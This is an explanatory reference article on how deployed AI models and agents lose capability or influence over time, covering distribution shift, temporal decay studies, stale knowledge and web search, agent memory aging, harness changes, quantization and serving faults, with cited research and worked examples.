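# How deployed AI systems lose capability or influence over time

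## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to lose capability or influence?

A deployed AI system is one that people use for practical work, such as a public chatbot or a coding assistant inside a company. After its release, it may become worse at its work. It may also stay just as good but lose users to newer systems, or stop running because its developer switches it off or someone else withdraws the computers or authority it depends on. These changes have different causes, and a single model can decline while AI as a whole advances, so a few terms need defining first.

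### Models, versions and lineages

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength set by a number called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. After training, the weights determine how the model responds. They are stored as a computer file, so anyone who copies the file has a copy of the model.

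A model's weights do not wear out. A system from 2024 answers a query today exactly as it did on its release day, and this is the starting point of *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), a study of sales on a marketplace for AI models. The study examines model versions, each a fixed set of weights released on a given date under a given name. Everyday names are less precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that ChatGPT, for instance, is a product that combines several models of different sizes. Its developer, OpenAI, can change these models without renaming the product.

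A lineage is a developer's series of successive model versions, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 as retired in the summer of 2026, Opus 4.5 as due to retire in January 2027, and five later versions, from 4.6 to 5.5, as still in full service. The lineage therefore continues even as its older versions are retired. A lineage can also end. OpenAI's equivalent list, *Deprecations*, recommends a substitute for nearly every model, but none for the video generator Sora 2, which OpenAI withdrew from its developer service in September 2026.

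Both lists depend on the distinction between deprecation and retirement. Deprecation is a developer's notice that it no longer recommends a model and will withdraw it. Retirement is the date the developer stops serving the model. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median time from release to retirement is sixteen months. Developers may keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic, for example, has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models long term.

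The frontier is the capability of the best model available at a given time, whoever made it. Zhang and colleagues compute it each week as the highest capability among the versions then available. They can only count models that outsiders can test. Developers also use models internally that the public knows little about, so a frontier computed from public models may be lower than the capability of the best model in use.

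### The harness around the model

A model alone takes in text or images and produces an output. To do a job over many steps, it needs a harness, which is the software that supplies memory, tools and prompts and feeds the results of each action back to the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model.

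A deployed system can get better or worse without any change to its weights, because the harness can make a large difference to what those weights achieve. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, attempted 50 coding tasks from the SWE-Bench Mobile benchmark. It scored 2% in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and 12% in Cursor, a commercial one. If those scores are plain success rates, the model completed one task in OpenCode and six in Cursor, which is too few to trust the exact ratio. Still, the difference shows why a statement about capability has to name the whole system and the setting. Bengio and colleagues include the setting in their glossary, which defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

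### Capability and influence

Absolute capability is what a system can do on a fixed set of tasks. The usual measure is a benchmark, a standard test that is the same for every system, though benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Relative capability is how the system compares with the alternatives available at the time. It can fall when other developers release better systems, even if absolute capability stays the same.

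Influence is how much a system affects the world. One rough way to think about it is as a product of four factors:

influence ≈ skill × users or running copies × permissions × compute

A system's influence depends partly on how skilled it is relative to the alternatives, and partly on how many people use it or how many copies of it run at once. A system adds little if its users could get the same answers elsewhere. A model that serves millions of people has more influence than an equally skilled one in a laboratory.

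Permissions are what the people in charge allow the system to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do separately from what it may do. At the second of the five permission levels, an agent only recommends, and people carry out every step. At the fourth, it pursues a goal within set limits, and nobody approves its individual actions. An agent's capability limits how high its permission level should sensibly be, but the organisation chooses the level within that limit and can later raise or lower it without changing the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar argument, using an example agent whose autonomy varies across five levels while its model's capability stays constant.

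Compute is shorthand for computing resources, meaning chips and the software and data centres that support them. It limits how many copies of a model can run and how long each can work on a problem. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, solve harder problems partly by using more compute. Compute is also scarce, and Anthropic says it retires old models to ensure capacity for new ones.

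The formula is an aid to thinking, not a measured law. Nobody has put its four factors on common scales, and they overlap. For example, compute limits how many copies can run, so the last factor would have to mean compute per copy to avoid counting the same chips twice. Skill also attracts users, and an agent with a good record may get wider permissions. The formula also ignores anything a system leaves behind, such as the code it wrote last year.

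The product form does capture the fact that a zero in any factor gives zero overall. A highly capable model with no running copies does nothing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) is a partial precedent. It rates an agent's "efficacy", its causal impact on its surroundings, by how much control the agent has within an environment and how consequential that environment is. Its examples include a financial adviser that only recommends trades and another that executes trades worth millions of dollars. An agent that can only observe is rated zero in every environment, whether simulated, physical or reached through human intermediaries. Above zero, however, the ratings rise one step at a time along each dimension, which is closer to adding than to multiplying, and the paper presents them as heuristics. It supports the idea that impact depends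 on setting as well as skill, but not any particular formula for combining the two.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer releases a version that scores 60 out of 100 on a fixed test, the best score of any model at the time, and receives 30% of all AI use. Over the next two years, nobody changes its weights or harness. Rivals release better models, the best available score rises to 80, and the version's share of use drops to 1%. Over the same period, total AI use grows from 100 units to 3,000.

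| Quantity (invented numbers) | At release | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version's score | 60 | 60 | Level |
| Best score available | 60 | 80 | Rose |
| The version's score divided by the best score | 1.00 | 0.75 | Fell |
| The version's share of all use | 30% | 1% | Fell |
| Total use of AI, in units | 100 | 3,000 | Rose |
| The version's own use, in units | 30 | 30 | Level |

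Absolute capability stayed level, while relative capability fell by a quarter. The change in influence depends on how use is measured. With share of use, and with permissions and compute per copy unchanged, the product falls to 0.75 × 1/30, or one fortieth of its starting value. With the version's own use, it falls only to 0.75. The version still does the same 30 units of work, so this drop comes entirely from the better alternatives its users now have.

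A system's share of a market can collapse while its level of use stays fairly steady. Zhang and colleagues found that versions at or near the frontier lost most of their share of marketplace revenue within a year. But among the versions still on sale then, the median one earned only about 8% less, because the marketplace's total revenue had grown roughly twelvefold. That growth was unusually fast. If the marketplace had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the same versions' earnings would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

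The example doesn't specify who made the model that scores 80. If the same developer made it, only the earlier version fell behind, and the developer's lineage stayed at the frontier. If a rival made it and the developer released nothing better in the meantime, the lineage fell behind too.

### The forces at work

Six forces account for most of the ways in which a deployed system can lose capability or influence.

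| Force | What happens | Factor it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The data a model meets in use come to differ from its training data | Skill |
| Ageing of agents | An agent's memory and other stored state deteriorate while its weights stay fixed | Skill |
| Forgetting under updates | Further training on something new erases earlier skills | Skill |
| Displacement by newer models | Better alternatives appear and users move to them | Relative skill, then users |
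| Retirement | The developer stops serving the model | Users and running copies |
| Withdrawal of compute or permission | Someone cuts off the machines a system runs on, or narrows what it may do | Compute or permissions |

Distribution shift is easy to miss because the model's score on a test from the year of release will not change. As users bring different work, that score becomes less predictive of how well the model performs on it.

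An agent's answers can get worse over time while its model remains as capable as before, because the ageing takes place in the harness, the software around the model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with frozen weights still changes as it compresses its record of past sessions and searches a growing store of memories. In one of the paper's examples, a personal planner keeps enforcing a dietary restriction after the user has lifted it.

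Forgetting, by contrast, involves a change to the weights. Developers sometimes keep a model current by training it further on new material, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a way for capabilities to accumulate over successive rounds. The new training can instead erase an ability the model had before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Because any change to the weights makes a new version, the loss is a difference between one version and the next rather than a change within either.

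Retiring or withdrawing a model reduces access to it without changing what it can do. How much access is lost depends on who holds the weights. If only the developer has them, retirement ends the model's use everywhere the developer served it. If the weights are open, meaning anyone can download and run them, the developer can close its own service but cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

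### Three forms of the monotone growth assumption

In mathematics a monotone quantity is one that never reverses direction. The monotone growth assumption is the idea that AI capability or influence only rises or stays level, and never falls. People seldom say which capability or whose influence they mean, and the assumption takes three forms accordingly:

1. **For one version:** once a version is in use, neither its capability nor its influence falls.
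2. **For the frontier:** the best model available at any later date is at least as capable as the best model available now.
3. **For the total influence of AI:** the combined effect of all AI systems on the world never shrinks.

The frontier form is the most familiar. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, offered it as a rule of thumb in advice published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024): "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." A more cautious version appears in forecasts. Bengio and colleagues report that most experts expect AI to continue to improve, and they present four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, that range from stagnation to acceleration and include no decline.

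"Is it safe to assume that AI capability only grows?" covers whether any of the three forms is true, but their definitions show that one can be true while another is false. The frontier is the capability of the best version available at a given time. It can keep rising while every existing version declines, as long as better ones keep arriving, and it falls only if the best version worsens or disappears before an equally capable one is ready. Total influence is closer to a sum over every running system, so it could shrink while the frontier advanced, for instance if governments withdrew permission from many ordinary systems in the same year a laboratory released the most capable model yet.

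## How does a changing world make an unchanged model worse?

A model with fixed weights can become less accurate over time because people ask about new events and write in new ways, and because the correct answers to some old questions change.

### How distribution shift works

Training adjusts a model's weights to make its average error low on a large set of examples. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, x, with its right answer, y. The distribution of the examples, P(x, y), describes how often each pairing occurs, and the weights end up suited to the common pairings. After deployment, the inputs and their right answers may follow a different distribution, and then a low average error in training no longer guarantees a low average error in use.

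The distribution has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each kind of input appears, and P(y | x) is which answer is right for a given input. Either can change without the other.

A model's accuracy can fall because its inputs change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, gives the example of a diagnostic model that learned from elderly patients and then serves younger ones. The rules of diagnosis are the same for both groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right for 95% of elderly patients and 70% of younger ones. If 90% of patients are elderly, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If only half are elderly, its overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, although it is as accurate as before on each group.

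Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input. For example, the answer to "Who is the chief executive of PayPal?" used to be Alex Chriss, but since 1 March 2026 it has been Enrique Lores. A model whose training data ends before the change will tend to get the question wrong.

The two kinds of change require different monitoring. A hospital can tell from its intake records that its patients are younger than before, without knowing whether any diagnosis was correct. Concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged, so the hospital needs recent cases with confirmed diagnoses to detect it.

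### Measuring the speed of decay

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, devised a score for how fast a model's performance on a task declines as the gap between its training and test data grows. They trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on data from different periods and tested them all on the same data, which could be later or earlier than the training data. If they had tested each copy on different data, a harder test in one year would have looked like decay.

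Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model that learned from period t′ and faces a test from period t. Then define

D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

The term in brackets is the performance gap between that model and one whose training data matches the test period. The sign function is −1 when the training data is older than the test data, +1 when it is newer and 0 when they match. Models tend to do worse on text from before or after their training period, so a graph of the gap alone would rise and then fall. The sign function turns this into a line that keeps rising. TD(t), the temporal degradation for test period t, is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the values of D plotted against t′. The final TD score is the average of TD(t) over all test periods.

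Here is a small case with invented scores.

| Training year | Test on 2021 | Test on 2022 | Test on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| 2022 | 77 | 80 | 76 |
| 2023 | 72 | 77 | 80 |
| **TD(t)** | **4.0** | **4.5** | **5.0** |

On the 2022 test, the 2021 model scores 6 points below the 2022 model, and its training data is older, so D = −6. The 2022 model has D = 0. The 2023 model scores 3 points below the 2022 model, and its data is newer, so D = +3. With three evenly spaced years, the best-fitting slope is the last value minus the first, divided by two, which gives (3 − (−6)) / 2 = 4.5 points a year. The other two columns give 4.0 and 5.0, so the TD score is 4.5.

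The real scores varied widely between tasks. Most are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The summarization score measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Task in Luu and colleagues' study | Points lost per time period |
|---|---|
| Naming the party of a US politician from a tweet | 7.72 |
| Naming the publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
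| Summarizing news | 1.38 |
| Naming the main framing of a news article | 0.98 |
| Telling people, places and organisations apart in tweets | 0.96 |
| Predicting the star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

A classifier trained on politicians' tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on tweets from that year but 48.4 on tweets from 2020. One trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the same 2020 test. Part of the drop came from a change in who was tweeting. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Performance on restaurant reviews, whose vocabulary changed little, hardly declined. But the type of text alone doesn't determine how fast performance declines, since the task with the fastest decline and one of those with the slowest both use tweets. Politicians' topics and opponents change within a few years, while the cues used in the slower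 task, recognizing people's names, mostly stay the same.

### Decay in other kinds of model

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four types of ordinary predictive model, from linear regression to a neural network, on each of 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from some number of days later. They measured degradation as the ratio of the later error to the error at training time, where 1 meant no degradation. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs.

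That figure counts the pairs that got worse but doesn't measure how much worse they got. Some models of patient traffic and weather kept almost the same error for several years. On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate throughout.

Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes and concluded that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data cannot fully explain. That conclusion is hard to accept as stated, because a fixed model's expected error depends only on the model and the distribution of inputs and answers. If the error rises and stays up, that distribution has changed, even if the quantity being predicted looks smooth on a chart. Their comparison does show that the same change can ruin one model and barely affect another, so an operator cannot tell when a model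 has gone bad by watching the data alone.

Hospitals provide some of the longest records of models in realistic conditions. Guan, Bates and Zhou summarize a study of 1.83 million patient discharges in Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths in hospital stayed useful for more than a year and then declined gradually. Another study followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models continued to rank higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would then treat too many or too few people.

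The same review cites tests in which GPT-4 changed its answers to radiology questions over several months, 25.5% of the time in one case. These tests are weak evidence about unchanged models because OpenAI may have changed the model without changing its name, and a chatbot's answers can vary between runs even when the model stays the same.

A developer might hope to prepare a model for the future in advance. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this on six tasks, including news summarization and the classification of satellite images. They trained a model on each period in turn, saved its weights each time and tried to estimate better weights for later periods from the saved ones alone. One method averaged past weights. Another extended their recent direction of travel:

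future weights ≈ latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights) / time between them

where α sets the size of the step. No method consistently beat simply using the latest weights. Even when the researchers chose α with the help of future data, the best value was often below one and sometimes negative, meaning that a step backwards would have worked better. The models were small, with at most 770 million weights, but the underlying difficulty doesn't depend on size. Past data cannot reveal which way the world will turn unless one assumes something about how it changes. The usual remedy is to train on newer data, which has costs of its own ("Do updates make a model forget what it could do?").

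### Stale knowledge in language models

A language model's declared knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test built from dated events, found that declared cutoffs can differ from measured ones by months or years. Different phases of training also add knowledge up to different dates, so one model can have several partial cutoffs.

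A model's knowledge also becomes sparser well before its cutoff. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the current guideline became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. They suggest, plausibly, that newer guidelines appear less often in the training data because people have had less time to cite and discuss them.

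How much worse an unchanged model does on new text depends on how much of that text is about recent matters. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predicted newly published text. Performance stayed flat on Wikipedia and worsened on BBC news. In samples from the two sources, about 98% of the Wikipedia text concerned historical matters and about 92% of the BBC text concerned recent ones.

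Researchers also gave models forecasting questions. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 answered 66% correctly on questions from before its release and 43% on questions from July and August 2024. Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, fell only from 27% to 24% because its accuracy was already low. These drops overstate the decay of any one skill, because a model has to predict later events but may have learned the outcomes of earlier ones in training.

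Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, ran a larger test of the same kind, with 31,510 questions generated from daily news between 2020 and 2024. GPT-4, with a cutoff of April 2023, scored 66.8% on multiple-choice questions about 2022, 56.4% for 2023 and 51.6% for 2024. When models were given the article containing the answer, accuracy was around 90%, but for most models it still declined slightly over time. Dai and colleagues infer that the models' understanding of current language had become outdated, as well as their factual knowledge. The questions were different each month, so some of the decline could be due to later questions being harder.

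A model with stale knowledge can also mistake real information for fabrication. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models detect fabricated citations. Four models' false-alarm rates rose by 35 to 62 percentage points on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too new to be in the models' training data. The wording of the prompt alone could shift such rates by 10 to 37 points, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

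### How far search cures the problem

Most deployed assistants can now search the web, which gives them current information without changing their weights. This works well for simple facts. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as footballers' clubs and drug labels. Of the direct questions it answered, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, got 23.3% right from memory and 93.5% right with search.

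Many of the remaining errors came from shallow reading. In one test, five months after PayPal replaced Alex Chriss, Luna had to check the claim that he ran the company. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Across seven model set-ups, 6.4% of answers based only on the short extracts in a results list were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers for which the model opened a page and cited it.

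Search leaves more errors on harder questions. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested thirteen models on questions that require several steps of reasoning about fast-changing facts. Search raised accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4, the best model, but only from 15.3% to 17.4% for Gemma-4-31B. Hu and colleagues then reran the questions that the two leading models had failed, giving them only the correct evidence. In the most common kind of failure, the model answered correctly from that evidence alone but had gone wrong when conflicting pages appeared beside it.

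Tests like this may understate how much models depend on search for real news. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) point out that some well-known tests of fresh knowledge keep the same questions for years while the answers change slowly, so a strong model can get many right from memory. Hu and colleagues' collection includes one of these tests, FreshQA, and GPT-5.4 answered 69.4% of that part without searching.

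In medicine the results are mixed. Guan, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5 two research tools that could look up guidelines. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, and the other lowered it to 76.6%. In a failure they examined, the model had found the right guideline along with other documents that disagreed with it.

Old pages stay online, so search can make a model's answer worse. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this by adding one genuine but outdated document to questions that models had answered correctly from memory. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, though neither model was told to trust it. In a stress test on GPT-5.5, outdated documents overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Because the researchers supplied the documents, these figures don't show how often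 ordinary searches cause this error.

In the same study, giving models the date of a document and the date of the question changed their answers only modestly. But when the prompt stated exactly when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases. Publishers that clearly mark withdrawn guidance could therefore help old models as well as human readers.

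Search repairs much of the loss on plain facts if the model opens the right page. It helps less when the evidence conflicts, and it makes answers depend on the harness and the state of the web. If an agent stores its own notes, those can also become outdated, as "How can an agent deteriorate while its model stays the same?" explains.

### When others adapt to a fixed model

The changes so far happened for reasons unrelated to any particular model. People can also change the world in response to what a model can do. Suppose a fixed model can find and exploit 40 flaws in some widely used software. The software's makers can run the same model, find the same flaws and repair them. If they repair a quarter of the remaining flaws each month, and new code adds two that the model could exploit, the number F follows

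F next month = 0.75 × F this month + 2

In an invented example, a model can find 40 flaws in a piece of software. As developers repair flaws, that number falls to 32, then 26, and eventually settles near 8, where monthly repairs equal new flaws. The model would still find 40 flaws in a saved copy of the original software, so its absolute capability has not changed, but it can find only a fifth as many in the current version.

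If criminals use one fixed model to write scam messages, the operator of a fraud or spam filter can collect those messages, or generate more with the same model, and train the filter to recognize them. The model cannot learn from being blocked, but its users can write new prompts, give it better tools, or look for targets that have not installed the latest security fixes. A fixed model therefore loses the most reach to these defenses when its users are slow to change their methods and its targets update quickly.

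The same process can work against defenders. If nobody updates a spam filter, spammers can alter their messages until some get through. The filter would then miss more new spam, even though its score on last year's spam would stay the same.

Measuring this effect would require running one fixed model repeatedly against successive versions of the same software or filter. SealQA, another part of Hu and colleagues' collection, offers a looser parallel, because each of its questions was revised until leading models consistently failed it. GPT-5.4, a later model, scored 54.7% on these questions with search, against 85.7% on FreshQA. SealQA's questions are also harder in general, so revising them to defeat models could explain only part of that gap.

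Adaptation can also help old models. Zhu, Chen and colleagues found that new scientific papers became markedly easier for existing models to predict around March 2024, when use of ChatGPT was at a peak. They suggest that people had begun to write more like language models. Authors who used chatbots to draft their papers would produce the same effect. In either case, the unchanged models did better because the papers had become more like the text that models write.

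## How can an agent deteriorate while its model stays the same?

The harness around an agent's model keeps changing after training has fixed the weights. The agent's memory grows with each session, and the company that runs the agent edits its instructions, updates its software and moves the model between machines. These changes can improve the agent ("Is it safe to assume that AI capability only grows?") or make it worse, even without any forgetting in the weights ("Do updates make a model forget what it could do?").

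### Four ways an agent's memory fails

An assistant that works with someone for months usually cannot reread every past conversation before each answer, so it relies on notes and summaries or searches a store of old messages. *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, by Zhu and colleagues, introduces AgingBench, a test that groups failures in this kind of memory into four mechanisms.

Compression aging is the loss of details when an agent shortens its records. The agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what anyone will ask. For example, it might summarize months of messages about a house renovation and leave out the hallway paint code, which the owner needs a year later.

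In interference aging, the detail is still in memory, but similar entries keep the assistant from retrieving it. For example, a user asks for their library card number, and the assistant gives them their uncle's.

Revision aging happens when a fact changes and the agent keeps using the old version. For example, a person switches gyms, but the assistant emails the old gym to book a class. Questions about the changes, such as how many gyms the person has used, are even harder because the answer depends on the whole series of updates.

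Maintenance aging results from work people do on the agent, such as replacing the model that writes its notes. After an upgrade, an assistant might have no record of a food allergy it had noted months earlier.

### How large the losses are

Zhu and colleagues generated long conversation histories for six kinds of assistant, including a research assistant, a coding assistant and a personal planner. They planted three things in otherwise ordinary conversations: facts about the user, later changes to some of those facts, and similar facts about other people. They tested ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs, each 50 to 200 sessions long. In the main runs, which had 50 sessions, the agent answered questions at ten checkpoints from session 8 onwards. The answers were names or numbers, so a program could mark them against a key.

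The table gives results at session 50 for six of the memory systems, all using GPT-6 Luna. The middle column is the drop in accuracy since session 8 on facts still in memory.

| How the agent remembers | Facts missing from memory (compression) | Accuracy lost on facts still in memory (interference) | Changed facts answered with an old value (revision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores every exchange and searches them (Naive RAG) | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
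| Extracts items and searches them (MemoryOS) | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Extracts items and searches them (SimpleMem) | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
| Edits a notebook after each session | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Rewrites one summary after each session | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Keeps the latest session and summarizes the rest | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Systems that keep everything often retrieve the wrong fact. Systems that rewrite a short summary are more likely to have the latest value of something that keeps changing, but they lose facts that the user mentioned only once. The 4% in the last row counts only outdated answers, so the other 96% may include answers that were wrong because the system had lost the fact.

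One of the histories shows how a summary loses a fact. In session 4, the user named a favourite cosmetics brand. By session 30, the line about it had moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the growing summary. The summary then exceeded its word limit, and by session 35 the software had cut off the end, including the brand.

A stronger model helps only with the parts of the job that the model does. When the agent had the full history in its prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on facts fell from 93% at session 8 to 8% at session 50, while GPT-6 Luna's fell only from 100% to 94%. In the notebook, which the model writes itself, GPT-4o mini lost 76% of the facts and GPT-6 Luna lost 9%. But when the agent had to search the stored exchanges, accuracy fell 37 points with both models, because neither could use a passage that the search had not returned.

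GPT-6 Luna still usually miscounted how many values a fact had taken, even when it had every conversation available. In a longer test of 200 sessions, in which some facts took 30 successive values, it gave the correct current value 83% of the time but the correct number of values only 6% of the time.

These percentages don't measure how fast real assistants decline. The histories are synthetic, and the main test puts as much competing material into 50 sessions as the longer test puts into 200. Real users may also repeat important facts or correct mistakes, which would slow the decline. But most of the questions are direct requests for a specific fact. Accuracy was lower when the researchers instead gave the agent a task that depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my current nutritionist". Zhu and colleagues leave comparison with real deployment records to future work.

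Some evidence comes from a real product, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. When a conversation runs out of room, Codex summarizes it and starts again from the summary, a step known as compaction. Tibo (2025), writing for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The team changed the software to avoid summarizing summaries.

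### Finding the faulty part

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the agent failed to record a fact, failed to find it or misread it. Zhu and colleagues separate these by asking the same question under three conditions. First, the agent works normally. Next, a perfect search gives it every relevant item from its own memory, including similar items that might mislead it. Finally, it receives the relevant passages from the original conversations, so neither its notes nor its search can be at fault. The differences in accuracy give three errors:

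search error = accuracy with perfect search − normal accuracy

writing error = accuracy with original passages − accuracy with perfect search

use error = 100% − accuracy with original passages

Suppose a hypothetical agent scores 60% normally, 75% with perfect search, and 98% when given the original passages instead of its notes. It loses 15 points to search errors, 23 to poorly written notes, and 2 to errors in using the information, so improving the notes would raise the score most.

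In one real case, seven memory systems were asked which bank the user's budgeting app worked with, and six named the bank linked to another person's app. Three of the six answered correctly when given the right items from their own memory, so their search was at fault. The other three answered correctly only when given the original conversation. One of these, Mem0, had recorded both apps but not which bank the user's app worked with.

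GPT-6 Luna rarely misused the relevant passages when it saw nothing else, with an error rate of at most 3% at session 50. The error rate was higher, up to 20% with Mem0, when the same passages appeared among the other material that the agent would normally have seen. The 3% is therefore a minimum for how often an agent misuses evidence it has been given.

### Replacing the model inside a running agent

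Zhu and colleagues measured maintenance aging by replacing, at session 30, the model that wrote the agent's memory. The new model inherited the existing memory and did all later writing, while the old one kept answering the questions. A second run without the replacement showed how many facts the agent would have lost anyway.

Changing the model most affected the memories that the model rewrites. When GPT-4o mini took over from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost 18 percentage points more of its early facts than in the undisturbed run, and the rewritten summary lost 24 points more. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, the notebook kept 21 points more.

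An upgrade can also destroy knowledge. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5, the system that keeps the latest session and summarizes the rest lost 64 points more of its early facts. The likely cause is how Haiku 5.5 summarizes, because it also lost 88% of facts when it managed this kind of memory from the start, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5.

Results for systems that search stored exchanges or extracted items changed by three points at most. Results for the others varied greatly between histories. The 24-point average, for example, had a standard deviation of 50 points, so an operator could not use it to predict the effect of a particular upgrade. Keeping the original conversations alongside any summary would at least make the lost facts recoverable.

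### When the company changes the harness

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in spring 2026. The company says direct access to the same models through its developer service was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the models did before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Users preferred better answers to shorter waits, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug. The software should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but instead cleared it at every turn from then on. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep final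 responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but the instruction lowered performance by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

Anthropic's account gives a measured loss only for the third change, which was 3%. The account establishes that the harness caused a decline, but not how large the total decline was.

### Compressed weights

Companies also change how they run a model. One way to save money is quantization, which rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. A model with 27 billion weights occupies 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding technically changes the weights, but a company can offer the model under the same name.

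Agents seem to lose little from 4-bit quantization. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares coding agents with and without it in eight pairings and finds no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of them. But final scores can hide some damage. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), agents with 4-bit weights had more tool calls fail but usually recovered by trying again, and the test allowed ten failures per task. Retrying helps less when a mistake takes effect immediately, as when an agent emails the wrong person.

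Heavier compression can make a model much worse at long tasks while barely affecting its performance on short ones. *NariQ* (2026) cites a 3-bit version of the model Qwen3.8-27B that scored 96.9% on a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks that take about 150 tool calls each, the 3-bit version fully solved only 63% as many tasks as the original.

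A small rise in the error rate per step could produce a gap like this. Suppose that any error ruins a task and that compression raises the chance of an error at each step from 0.1% to 0.4%. Success on a five-step task falls from 99.5% to 98.0%. On a 150-step task it falls from 86% to 55%, which is 64% of the original rate. Real agents can correct some errors, so these figures are only illustrative.

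These experiments measure how much performance users would lose if a company quantized its model. They are not evidence that any particular company has secretly done so, and Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

### Routing and software faults

Large services spread requests over many machines, so a fault in some machines can give some users worse answers than others. This happened to Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic confirmed in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes of the reported problems and put fixes in place. According to log entries quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), one bug lowered the quality of responses to "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests for almost a month, and a second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 for ten days.

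*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's later technical account, in which the share of affected Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16%. The paper also mentions routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. Such figures count affected requests and don't measure how much worse the answers were.

With open weights, many companies can serve the same model, so users can infer even less about the service from the model's name. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied such services in the last quarter of 2025. Providers of the same model differed in speed and in how much text they accepted at once, so a document that one could process might be too long for another. When a request failed, some providers returned an empty reply marked as a success, which an agent's harness could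 mistake for a real answer.

Li and colleagues did not measure answer quality, so their study cannot show that any provider made a model less accurate. Several models became faster during the quarter. The data came from AI Ping, a service that routes requests between providers. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which they declare as a conflict of interest.

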